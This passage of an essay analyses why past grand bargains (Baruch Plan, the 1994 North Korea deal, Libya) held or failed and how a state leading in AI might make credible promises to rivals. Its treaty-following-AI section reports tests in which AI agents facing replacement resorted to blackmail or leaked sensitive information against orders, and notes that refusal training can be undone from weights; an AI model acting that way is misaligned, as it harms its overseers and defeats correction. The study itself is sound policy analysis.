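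Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, reversed the order five days later. He proposed banning nuclear weapons and requiring states to destroy their existing bombs within three months, according to Nuremberg.media's *Andrei Gromyko Proposes Banning Nuclear Weapons on Behalf of the USSR* (2021). Compliance checks would come afterwards. The United States would have lost its only advantage over the much larger Soviet army in Europe before anyone could check whether the Soviet programme had stopped.

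Ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for the American version of the plan at the end of December. The Soviet Union and Poland abstained, and the plan could not succeed without them. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

Neither state would accept a period in which it had given something up and the other had not. A better sequence might have shortened that period, but it would probably not have saved the plan. Stalin had ordered a crash programme in August 1945, and there is little evidence that he would have traded it for any promise. At Reykjavik, Reagan later cited the offer as evidence of American good faith, but the Soviets remembered it as an attempt to keep them from ever having the bomb.

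### The Agreed Framework with North Korea, 1994

On 21 October 1994, North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its small plutonium-producing reactor at Yongbyon and two larger reactors it was building. According to the Arms Control Association's *The U.S.-North Korean Agreed Framework at a Glance*, the deal ended an 18-month crisis during which the United States had considered bombing Yongbyon.

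The United States promised payments on very different schedules:

- Oil would make up for the lost electricity. Deliveries would start within three months and rise to 500,000 tons a year, according to the text in Atomic Archive's *Agreed Framework Between the United States of America and the Democratic People's Republic of Korea*.
- An international consortium would build two large power reactors of a kind less useful for making weapons, with a target date of 2003. North Korea would have to satisfy inspectors about its past activities before it received the main nuclear parts.
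- The United States would give formal assurances against the threat or use of nuclear weapons, reduce barriers to trade, and move towards exchanging ambassadors as the two sides settled their other disputes. NTI, an American organisation that works on nuclear security, lists these terms without any dates.

The short-term exchange worked for eight years. Inspectors lived at Yongbyon and confirmed that the reactor stayed off. The oil kept coming, but it was often late because Republicans who disliked the deal had won control of Congress less than three weeks after the signing. In total, the United States spent about $400 million, mostly on oil. *The U.S.-North Korea Nuclear Accord of October 1994*, an early Congressional Research Service report, noted that the nuclear parts of the deal had moved forward despite periodic deadlocks.

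The later payments did much worse. The consortium did not pour the first concrete for the reactors until August 2002, and it had finished only about a third of the work when it abandoned the project. The United States kept most of its sanctions until 2000 and never sent an ambassador. North Korea had secretly begun working on enriched uranium, another route to a bomb, with equipment and advice from Pakistan.

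American officials confronted North Korea about the uranium in October 2002, and the oil stopped soon afterwards. North Korea expelled the inspectors in December and restarted its reactor within about two months. It still had 8,000 used fuel rods sealed in cans at Yongbyon, which contained enough plutonium for perhaps half a dozen bombs. It tested its first bomb in October 2006.

People still disagree about who wrecked the 1994 Agreed Framework. North Korea clearly cheated, but it may have started because it doubted that the reactors and better relations would ever arrive, or because it always meant to keep a second route to a bomb open. While the deal lasted, the spent fuel rods gave North Korea a way to punish the United States if it failed to deliver what it had promised. They also helped the Americans, because the rods were stored in cans that let inspectors easily see that nobody had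 touched them.

### Libya, 2003 and 2011

Libya gave up its most valuable bargaining chip, its weapons programmes, almost at once. It had been under sanctions for years, partly for the 1988 bombing of an American airliner over Lockerbie, Scotland. The United Nations suspended its sanctions after Libya handed over two suspects in 1999, but the United States kept its own and asked about the weapons programmes. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2004), Muammar Gaddafi's intelligence chief approached British officials in March 2003, shortly before the invasion of Iraq, and offered to end the programmes in return for normal relations.

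Gaddafi announced the decision on 19 December. In January 2004 an American aircraft flew about 25 tonnes of documents and equipment, including parts for enriching uranium, to Tennessee. Libya joined the treaty banning chemical weapons that month and accepted stricter nuclear inspections in March.

In return, the United States ended its sanctions, exchanged ambassadors with Libya and muted its opposition to the regime, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *The 2003 Bargain with Qaddafi*. These benefits came more slowly than Libya expected. The Stimson Center's *Lessons from Libya's Nuclear Disarmament 20 Years On* describes growing frustration by late 2004, when the United States was still lifting trade restrictions and the weapons sales Libya had hoped for had not happened. The two countries restored full diplomatic relations in 2006.

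Libya had also wanted a security guarantee but did not get one. The Wilson Center's *Giving Up on the Bomb* reports that American and British negotiators signalled they would sell it military equipment, but that exactly what they promised is still unclear. In March 2011, after Gaddafi's forces attacked an uprising and threatened Benghazi, the Security Council authorised force to protect civilians. NATO aircraft helped the rebels win, and rebels killed Gaddafi in October.

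The Western governments attacked Libya in 2011 because of a revolt that nobody had foreseen. They broke no written promise to Libya, and they hadn't disarmed it in 2003 in order to attack it later. This is close to the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe, since the leaders and circumstances had changed but Libya was still weak. Keeping the programme may not have saved Gaddafi anyway, because many of his centrifuge parts were still in their crates and Libya was probably years from a bomb.

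Within days of the first air strikes on Libya in 2011, North Korea's foreign ministry called the 2003 deal "an invasion tactic to disarm the country".

### Did early payments and physical limits last longer?

| Case | Main compensation | When it was due | Who could enforce it | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| German unification | 15 billion marks, a ceiling on German forces, disputed assurances about NATO | Money and troop cuts by about 1994, assurances with no end date | Moscow, until its troops left | Germany paid and kept to the ceiling. NATO expanded. |
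| Britain and the United States | Equal canal tolls, goodwill | From the canal's opening in 1914 | Nobody | Congress broke the promise on tolls in 1912 and restored it in 1914. |
| Baruch Plan | Nuclear technology, then the end of the American arsenal | In stages without dates, weapons last | An authority that did not yet exist | The Soviet Union refused, and no exchange took place. |
| Agreed Framework | Oil, two reactors, better relations | Oil every year, reactors by 2003, relations undated | North Korea, by restarting its reactor | Oil arrived until 2002. The reactors and ambassadors did not. |
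| Libya | An end to sanctions, normal relations | Over the next few years | Nobody, once the equipment had gone | The United States delivered slowly, then joined the 2011 intervention. |

On the whole, money and physical limits held better than open-ended political promises. Germany delivered its payments and troop cuts, and Libya never got its equipment back. The oil shipments and the freeze at Yongbyon lasted eight years. Of the political promises, only equal canal tolls survived in the long run, after a lapse. Normal relations with North Korea never came about, and those with Libya did not protect its government. NATO's expansion counts as a broken promise only if Baker's words were a promise. The Budapest Memorandum fits the same pattern, since Russia delivered the reactor fuel but later broke its promise about Ukraine's borders.

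The form of payment seems to matter less than its timing. North Korea was promised oil and reactors, both payments in kind, but it never got the reactors because they were due at the end of a long process. Germany paid the Soviet Union in instalments while Soviet troops were still in the country, and hardly any of the money came in advance apart from the bank loan of 1990. The payments that worked were part of an exchange in which each side could stop if the other did.

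The comparison also favours the concrete promises because they were mostly easier to keep, which has little to do with enforcement. Germany could easily afford 15 billion marks and didn't want a bigger army, while a permanent limit on NATO would have bound the alliance for decades and denied other countries a choice they wanted. If Germany had promised to pay Moscow a share of its income forever, those payments might well have stopped too.

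An experiment can separate some of these explanations. In *Preventive Wars*, Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) had students in Nanjing play a game based on Fearon's problem for small sums. Two players divided 10 tokens in the first stage and another 10 in the second. The rising player made the offers, and the declining player could accept or fight for all 20 tokens. Fighting cost each player 5 tokens. The declining player had an 80% chance of winning a fight in the first stage and a 30% chance in the second.

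Fighting at once was therefore worth 20 × 0.8 − 5 = 11 tokens, while the rising player could hand over at most 10 before the power shift. The rising player could also announce a plan for the second stage but was free to ignore it. In theory the declining player should always have attacked in the first stage. The researchers then changed one condition at a time:

| Version of the game | First-stage attacks |
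|---|---|
| Basic game | 56.6% |
| Smaller power shift (70% chance of winning at first) | 41.0% |
| Binding plan for the second stage | 44.3% |
| Players chat for two minutes before each round | 28.9% |
| Same partner for all 20 rounds | 37.4% |
| Fighting costs 9 tokens | 26.8% |
| Fighting costs 1 token | 71.8% |

The rising players behaved much as Fearon would expect. In the basic game they gave away an average of 8.3 tokens in the first stage, when they were weak, but offered less than half a token once they were strong. Their announced plans had no measurable effect on whether the other player attacked. Abbink and colleagues also cite an earlier experiment by Kimbrough and Sheremeta, in which side payments reduced conflict only when they were binding.

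Large early payments helped. When fighting cost 9 tokens and the rising player handed over all 10 tokens in the first stage, the declining player attacked only 7.8% of the time. Letting the players chat helped more than a binding plan did, which the theory doesn't predict. Pairs who could chat often agreed on an equal split, either 5 tokens in each stage or all 10 at the start. In the binding version, the rising players offered too little in 42% of cases, so being able to make a firm promise helped less than it could have.

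The students earned only about $10 each, but the results suggest that diplomacy can make a deal more likely even when neither side can make a binding promise, and that making one is not enough if the offer is too small.

### How far the cases resemble a lead in AI

These five cases are famous and left a record of what the two sides proposed, so they are not a random sample. States that made no offer because they expected a refusal, or that quietly sabotaged a rival instead, would not appear. Five cases are also too few to separate the effect of timing from the other differences between them. Attempts at a grand bargain that failed before anyone owed a payment, such as the Haldane mission, are probably more common than this list suggests.

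In most of these cases, the losing side also kept more power than it might keep against a state with AI supremacy. Russia still had thousands of nuclear warheads when it withdrew its troops from Germany. Britain had the largest navy in the world. North Korea could shell Seoul, and China did not want the North Korean government to fall. In each case, the stronger state knew that the other side could still do serious damage.

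Libya had the least protection of the losing sides. It had no nuclear weapons and no powerful ally, and Russia and China abstained when the Security Council voted to authorise force. It most resembles a rival that has lost its ability to resist, and it was the only losing side whose government foreign forces helped to overthrow.

None of the stronger states had a decisive strategic advantage over every other power, not even the United States during its atomic monopoly of 1945–49. In May 1949 a committee of senior American officers, led by General Hubert Harmon, estimated that the planned atomic offensive would cut Soviet industrial capacity by 30 to 40%. It concluded that this would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender or stop its army from advancing into Western Europe.

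## Ways to make the promises hold

In most of the past bargains that worked, each side could stop delivering if the other stopped. A leader in AI would have to build that feature into a deal. It could finish paying while its rivals can still hurt it, or leave them some lasting means of punishing a default. The most speculative proposals would use the AI systems to enforce the leader's promises.

### Paying before the power shifts

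If the leader pays its rival in full while it is still vulnerable, it cannot default on the payment later. Even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage, it would have to seize the money to get it back, which takes more ill will than missing an instalment.

The leader would have to find the money early, before most of the wealth arrives. The United States solved a smaller version of this problem when it bought Louisiana in 1803. It gave France $11.25 million in bonds, which France sold at a discount to Dutch and British bankers. France got its cash, and the bankers took on the risk that the United States would stop paying. An AI leader could similarly borrow from its own citizens to pay a rival. After the power shift, it would owe the money to people who can vote and sue. But it could borrow only as much as lenders would risk on wealth that may never arrive.

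The rival may also take the money and keep developing advanced AI. Stafford and Trager (2022), in *The IAEA Solution*, argue that lump sums fail for this reason unless an authority can enforce the contract. The leader can reduce the risk by demanding that the rival give up, when it is paid, something it would need years to replace. Advanced chips might qualify if the rival is under export controls. But the rival would keep its researchers and algorithms, and could start again once it found new chips.

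### Assets in neutral hands

In an escrow arrangement, a neutral party holds assets until the two sides have done what they agreed to do. The United States and Iran used one to end the Tehran hostage crisis in January 1981. The United States moved nearly $8 billion of frozen Iranian assets to an account at the Bank of England in the name of Algeria's central bank. Algeria released the money when it confirmed that the 52 American hostages had left Iran.

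A second account, for American claims against Iran, worked less well. Iran promised to top it up whenever the balance fell below $500 million, but stopped doing so in the early 1990s. Money that a neutral party already holds is fairly safe, but future deposits still depend on the payer keeping its promise.

An AI leader could deposit a large sum with a third party before the power shift, and the third party would pay the rival every year for as long as the rival held back. The rival couldn't take all the money at once and go on racing, and the leader couldn't stop the payments if it changed its mind. But the third party would have to be one that neither side could pressure. Even Switzerland joined the European sanctions on Russia in 2022, so China would hardly regard a Swiss account as safe.

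Patell and Guest are more interested in deposits that the leader forfeits if it attacks. A country that AI had made rich might not mind losing the money, so they suggest depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts, or increasing the deposit as the economy grows. Increasing the deposit later has the same weakness as Iran's promise to top up its account. They also suggest returning the deposit only some years after the leader reaches an agreed level of AI, which would give the rival a period of relative safety in which to negotiate or catch up.

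The holder could destroy the deposit as soon as it noticed an attack, so the leader would have to seize the deposit and strike the rival at the same moment. A leader with a decisive strategic advantage could probably do both at once. Escrow therefore helps most while the leader is strong but not yet overwhelming.

### Small steps, and the last one

Two sides that distrust each other can exchange in small steps, so that neither loses much if the other defaults. But the payments have to keep ahead of the power shift. Suppose that the leader owes the rival 40, in four yearly payments of 10, and that the rival's ability to punish a default shrinks every year. (These figures, like the others in this section's examples, are invented.)

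| Year | Harm the rival could still do | Leader still owes, if payments begin in year 1 | Leader still owes, if payments begin in year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 45 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 35 | 30 | 40 |
| 3 | 25 | 20 | 30 |
| 4 | 15 | 10 | 20 |
| 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

If payments begin at once, the leader would always lose more by stopping than it would save. If they begin a year later, the leader owes 40 in year 2, but the rival can then do only 35 worth of harm, so the leader never makes the first payment.

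A separate problem arises when both sides know which step is the last. The side that delivers last has no future exchange to lose, so it may keep what it owes. The other side expects this and has no reason to take the step before. In theory, the same reasoning applies to every earlier step, so the exchange never starts.

The leader's promise to pay is more credible when neither side knows which year will be the last. Suppose that each year the rival's restraint is worth 15 to the leader, which then pays 5 for it, and that the rival stops cooperating for good after a default. By defaulting, the leader saves 5 but loses 10 for every further year the arrangement would have lasted. It therefore keeps paying if the chance of the arrangement lasting another year is above one in three. That chance falls as the leader approaches supremacy, because after that point the rival's restraint is worth little.

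Leskelä argues in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, written for the Center on Long-Term Risk, that repeated dealings between AI systems have a similar weakness. Most agents would rather be honest while the stakes are low, whatever they plan to do later. When the stakes are higher, agents also have fewer future dealings to protect, since one side may be able to eliminate the other. So even after ten years of punctual payments, a rival would have fairly little evidence that the next one would arrive.

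### Guarantors and courts

An outside guarantor promises to punish whichever side breaks the deal, so it needs both the strength and the will to do it. In the Locarno treaties of 1925, Britain and Italy guaranteed both Germany's borders with France and Belgium and the ban on German troops in the Rhineland. When German troops marched into the Rhineland in March 1936, neither guarantor used force. By definition, no guarantor could punish a country whose lead in AI had already given it a decisive strategic advantage.

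Before that point, the countries with the most leverage may be the leader's suppliers. The Dutch company ASML dominates the market for the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Taiwanese factories make most of those chips. If the Netherlands, Taiwan, Japan and South Korea all agreed to cut off a leader that defaulted, the leader would have a reason to keep paying until it could make the chips alone. But all four rely on the United States for military support, so China would doubt that they would enforce an American promise.

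Leskelä considers an artificial guarantor that several parties would build together and give far more computing power than any of them had. It would judge whether each party meant to keep its word. Building it would be expensive, and it might not work, because even a much more capable system may fail to understand a complicated mind. People still can't explain most of what goes on in the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*, which has only 302 neurons. A leader that owned most of the world's chips could also surpass the guarantor's computing power, unless it had handed over many of those chips beforehand.

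Domestic courts can delay a government that wants to stop paying, but only while the government obeys them. In *Law-Following AI 3*, O'Keefe adds that an AI working for the side that owes the money might corrupt the legal process in that side's favour. The other side could then have a good claim but be unable to win it at a reasonable cost.

### Giving away part of the advantage

A rising state can sometimes do better by stopping short of its full strength. In the earlier example, the leader's chance of winning a war would jump from 0.5 to 0.95 in a year, and it could not credibly promise its rival enough to prevent an attack. If the leader gives away enough of its new strength that its chance rises only to 0.83, its best credible promise is worth about 4 to the rival, as much as the rival could expect from fighting. The leader keeps about 6, compared with the 4 it would get from a war.

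Fearon understands the old European practice of "compensation" this way. Other powers expected a state that gained territory to let them make comparable gains, which gave them less reason to attack it. When Russia was winning a war against the Ottoman Empire in the early 1770s, Austria and Prussia feared it would become too strong. In 1772 all three took a piece of Poland. Each held its share with its own troops, so it didn't have to trust the others to deliver it. Poland lost nearly a third of its territory, and by 1795 it had ceased to exist.

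A state that waited for its compensation could end up with nothing. Napoleon III kept France neutral when Prussia fought Austria in 1866, partly because he hoped for territory on the Rhine or in Belgium. He expected a long war that would let him set his terms. Prussia won in seven weeks, and Bismarck then refused to give him anything.

An AI leader could compensate a rival with chips, copies of its models or help protecting its nuclear forces. These would keep working even if the leader later changed its mind, as long as they contained no hidden off switch. But chips and models age quickly, so a transfer that restored the balance this year might matter little in three years. Well-protected nuclear forces would probably keep their value for longer.

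How much supremacy the leader gives up depends on the kind of guarantee. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) discusses devices built into AI chips that would restrict how owners can use the chips. One possible guarantee is that AI development won't significantly change the balance of power among the major states. A leader that gave this guarantee would give up supremacy.

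A more modest guarantee is that a state's AI won't threaten other states' sovereignty, in particular by undermining their nuclear deterrents, even if the balance of power shifts. The leader could still be far ahead in wealth, science and conventional forces. It would give up only the ability to do whatever it liked to the others, which is also what makes its promises hard to believe. But some governments may want supremacy mainly for that ability, and they would not consider this guarantee modest. Patell and Guest also cite an estimate that the hardware could take several years to develop.

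### Vetoes and a slower lead

The leader could also give its rival a veto over some uses of the leader's AI. Thor nuclear missiles based in England around 1960 could be launched only if a British and an American officer each turned a key. Similarly, the rival might hold one of two digital keys needed to start a large training run or a military task in a data centre. The lock would enforce the deal as long as the leader had no unlocked data centre that could do the same job. It would keep working after the leader gained a decisive strategic advantage only if it covered every important system and the leader couldn't break it. The rival might also withhold its key to extract unrelated concessions, so the two sides would need to agree exactly what the key was for.

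A simpler approach is to slow the growth of the lead. Delaney argues that the gap in capabilities is what matters, and that China is unlikely to lose its standing if its AI always remains nearly as good as America's. A leader could promise to keep the gap below, say, a year by pausing its work or sharing what it learns. If the gap widened, the rival could start racing again while it still had a chance of catching up. But the rival would have to notice in time, and AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliably observing another state's progress is harder than supporters of deterrence admit.

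*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) goes furthest, proposing that the United States and China stop developing superintelligence until the problem of aligning it with human values is solved. They could attract other countries by offering security and access to AI infrastructure for permitted uses. These benefits resemble side payments, except that no country would be accepting another's supremacy in return.

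### Stafford and Trager's exchange of knowledge

In Stafford and Trager's proposal, the leader keeps its lead but does not let it grow. The state that is behind, which they call the laggard, stops pursuing "transformative AI", a breakthrough that changes the whole strategic situation. The leader shares its discoveries in "basic AI", their term for everything short of that breakthrough.

The model has two states and many periods. In each period a state decides whether to do research, which costs it 1 and may produce a discovery. A discovery brings income in every later period. If only one state has it, that state gets all the income, and if both have it, they split the income equally. Research also sometimes causes accidents that hurt both states. Nobody knows how many discoveries are needed to reach transformative AI. The first state to reach it earns a reward in every later period, and the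 other suffers a loss. Neither state makes any further decisions after that.

Under the pact, the laggard does no research. Whenever the leader makes a discovery, it shares an older one, so the gap between the two stays the same. The leader withholds only the final discovery, which brings transformative AI. If the leader fails to share, or the laggard starts research, the pact ends permanently and the race resumes.

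The constant gap makes the pact self-enforcing. If the leader paid in money instead, its lead would keep growing until the laggard could not catch up, and the leader could then stop paying. A laggard that foresaw this would resume racing shortly before that point, the leader would stop paying shortly before that, and the deal would unravel. Shared knowledge keeps the laggard as close as it was at the start, so its threat to resume racing stays as strong. The laggard keeps its side of the deal because it gets new knowledge without paying for research. Both states also suffer fewer accidents, since the laggard uses only what the leader has already tested.

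Money still works in some versions of the model, including a few where sharing knowledge doesn't. Sharing knowledge works better when basic discoveries come quickly but transformative AI is a long way off, because the gap between leader and rival would grow fast and the deal would have to last a long time.

The leader will share only with a laggard it fears, and the laggard will give up only a race that it expects to lose. In one of Stafford and Trager's examples, a discovery brings in 0.9 per period, winning the race is worth 1 per period, and losing it costs 4. Each shared discovery then moves 0.45 per period from the leader to the laggard, and the pact holds at only one size of gap:

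| Gap, in discoveries | The laggard would rather | The leader would rather | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | race | share | Race |
| 2 | accept the pact | share | Pact |
| 3 or more | accept the pact | keep its discoveries | Race |

They call this the Goldilocks effect. It appears when basic AI is valuable enough that even a distant laggard would keep racing. If basic AI is worth less, a laggard that is far enough behind either drops out on its own or accepts a deal. If it is worth too much, no deal works, whatever the gap. Higher stakes can make a deal easier to reach. If the penalty for losing the race is 1 in the example instead of 4, the deal fails at every gap, because the leader no longer minds a race enough to share anything.

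Neither state needs to see everything the other does. If the laggard can do research in secret, the pact can still hold when transformative AI is far off or accidents are likely, because the laggard then expects to lose more than it gains from secret research. If the leader can hide its discoveries, it can share one on a fixed schedule. But a run of bad luck may leave it with nothing to share, and the laggard can't tell this from cheating.

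*The IAEA Solution* is named after the agency that helps countries with civilian nuclear technology and checks that they aren't building bombs. Stafford and Trager's historical case is the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. The United States and the Soviet Union had at first agreed only to stop the spread of nuclear weapons. Other countries objected, including several that American intelligence had judged in 1958 to be within ten years of a bomb. The final treaty therefore also promised them access to peaceful nuclear technology. About 40 countries could build nuclear weapons, but only nine have.

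The technology may have mattered less than this suggests. The historian Dane Swango argues that the United States had not committed to helping states that renounced nuclear weapons, and that it also helped some states outside the treaty. Many of the countries that gave up the bomb also had American protection. Some research finds that civilian nuclear help makes a country more likely to seek nuclear weapons, although joining the treaty makes it less likely.

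A pact between the United States and China would be harder to reach, because China has its own leading programme and no protector. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) puts the American lead at around seven months and notes that states' incentives at the time of signing may be sensitive to the gap. The model can't show whether seven months is too much or too little, because it measures the gap in discoveries and nobody knows how many discoveries a month's lead represents.

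The pact also ends when the leader reaches transformative AI. The leader owes nothing after that, so it cannot default, but the laggard has no protection. In the example, the laggard accepts a loss of 4 per period forever because it would probably have lost the race anyway. The model also leaves out sabotage and war, which a state that feared for its survival might choose instead. Such a state would also want some other safeguard, such as nuclear weapons that it expects to keep working.

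### AI that refuses to break the treaty

A leader that used AI to run its armed forces, intelligence services and treasury could build its promises into those systems. *Treaty-Following AI* proposes AI agents that follow their government's instructions unless that would break a particular treaty. It suggests that states could use such agents to make almost irrevocable commitments to share the benefits of AI.

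Human officials already provide some protection of this kind, because some refuse illegal orders and others leak them to the press. Replacing them with AI agents that obeyed every order would remove that protection. *Treaty-Following AI* cites experiments in which machines complied with requests to cheat much more often than people did.

If it worked, this device could keep working even after one side gained a decisive strategic advantage, because that advantage would consist largely of AI systems that wouldn't help break the treaty. It suits promises of restraint better than promises of payment, because an agent can refuse to plan an attack, but a payment requires someone to act. The agents would have to make the payments themselves, or stop doing other government work whenever one was overdue.

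A rival could rely on such a system only if it believed all of the following:

- The agents refuse reliably, even when their owner disguises an order or splits it into harmless-looking parts.
- The leader can't secretly retrain or replace them. Patell and Guest note that anyone who has a model's weights, the numbers that store what it has learned, can cheaply undo the training that makes it refuse.
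- The leader has no hidden AI systems without the restriction.
- Every new generation of AI keeps the restriction.
- The leader can't break the treaty without these agents, for example by using people or ordinary software.

If the five conditions were independent and the rival were 90% sure of each, it would be only 59% sure that all of them would hold. The rival in the earlier example had to be 90% sure of a security guarantee before it would make a deal. To be that sure of all five conditions together, it would need to be about 98% sure of each.

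Current systems fall well short of the first condition. *Frontier agents don't comply with standards, even when instructed to* reports tests of AI agents in scenarios that would break European law. Every scenario involved something the developers' own usage policies arguably forbid, but the agents mostly did not refuse. *Treaty-Following AI* cites other tests in which agents that faced replacement resorted to blackmail or leaked sensitive information, often against direct orders. Lawfare's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* still describes the study of law-following AI as an emerging field. Developers presumably want their systems to follow their policies, but a treaty would have to hold even against an owner who wanted the training to fail. Even much more reliable training would therefore meet only part of what a rival needs.

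Inspectors would also have trouble predicting what a system would do. Leskelä thinks that AI built with current methods may be as hard to read as a human brain, even for other AI systems. Later systems might redesign themselves to be more transparent, but one could still have secretly arranged something in its surroundings beforehand. *A high-level model of AI bargaining* (DiGiovanni, 2026) mentions tools for reading a system's internal workings as one way to make its commitments verifiable. But DiGiovanni's model assumes that the commitments are fully credible, so it doesn't show whether such tools would work.

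Delaney hopes that AI will greatly improve lie detection, so that political leaders who sign a treaty can prove they mean to keep it. Present methods are nowhere near good enough. Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, passed two polygraph tests while spying for Moscow. Even a perfect test would show only whether the current government is sincere. It wouldn't show whether the next government would keep the treaty, or whether the same leaders would once they had far more power, and by then they could refuse to take the test again.

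Governments may not accept such limits on their AI. *In Claude We Trust* (Shany, 2026) describes the US Defense Department's confrontation with Anthropic over the company's limits on the use of its Claude models. A government that resists limits set by an American company would probably resist limits agreed with China even more.

Patell and Guest see dangers even if the technology works. The ability to change an AI's goals is an important safeguard against accidents, and the technology would deliberately weaken it. A method that locked in respect for other countries' sovereignty could also lock in a badly chosen rule.

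### Agreements made before anyone knows who will lead

A sharing agreement insures both states as long as either might still lose. In the earlier insurance example, where the winner's income rises to 300 and the loser's stays at 20, even a state that thinks it will probably win may sign. If it puts its own chance of winning below about 82%, it gains from a promise that the winner will pay the loser 100. At 90%, it would agree to a transfer of no more than about 27. States that want a large transfer should therefore agree on it before the race has a clear favourite, and the present American lead may already make this harder.

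Even a doubtful promise has some value. With equal chances of winning, a fully trusted agreement raised the value of the gamble from about 77 to 155. If the states see only an even chance that the winner will pay, the value still rises to about 110. That is reason enough to sign if a state gives up nothing by signing, but a state that had to give up its own programme in return would want the winner to be much more likely to pay.

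Once the race is over, the winner no longer needs insurance and has the same reason to default as a leader that made its promise later. O'Keefe imagines two companies agreeing to split their profits from artificial general intelligence. The winner's AI might create another agent that secretly earned money and sent it to the shareholders without passing it through the company. To prevent this, he suggests that both companies agree to use only AI that obeys the law and let a neutral inspector check their systems. In a dispute, neither could use AI that the other didn't have. He doesn't expect such an agreement to be foolproof.

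Agreements made before either state knows who will win may do more to strengthen enforcement than to strengthen the promise itself. A state that might lose has good reason to want strict inspections, large deposits and locks on both countries' systems. Once it knows it will win, it sees mainly the drawbacks of these measures.

The United States and the Soviet Union made an agreement of this kind in the Outer Space Treaty of 1967. They agreed that no country could claim the Moon, at a time when either might still have been the first to land people there. The Americans landed two years later and made no claim, and Congress declared that planting the flag was not a claim. This promise was easy to keep because nobody knew how to make money from the Moon. In 2015, when companies were planning to mine in space, Congress gave American firms the right to own what they extract. The United States considers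 this consistent with the treaty, but Russia and some other countries have objected.
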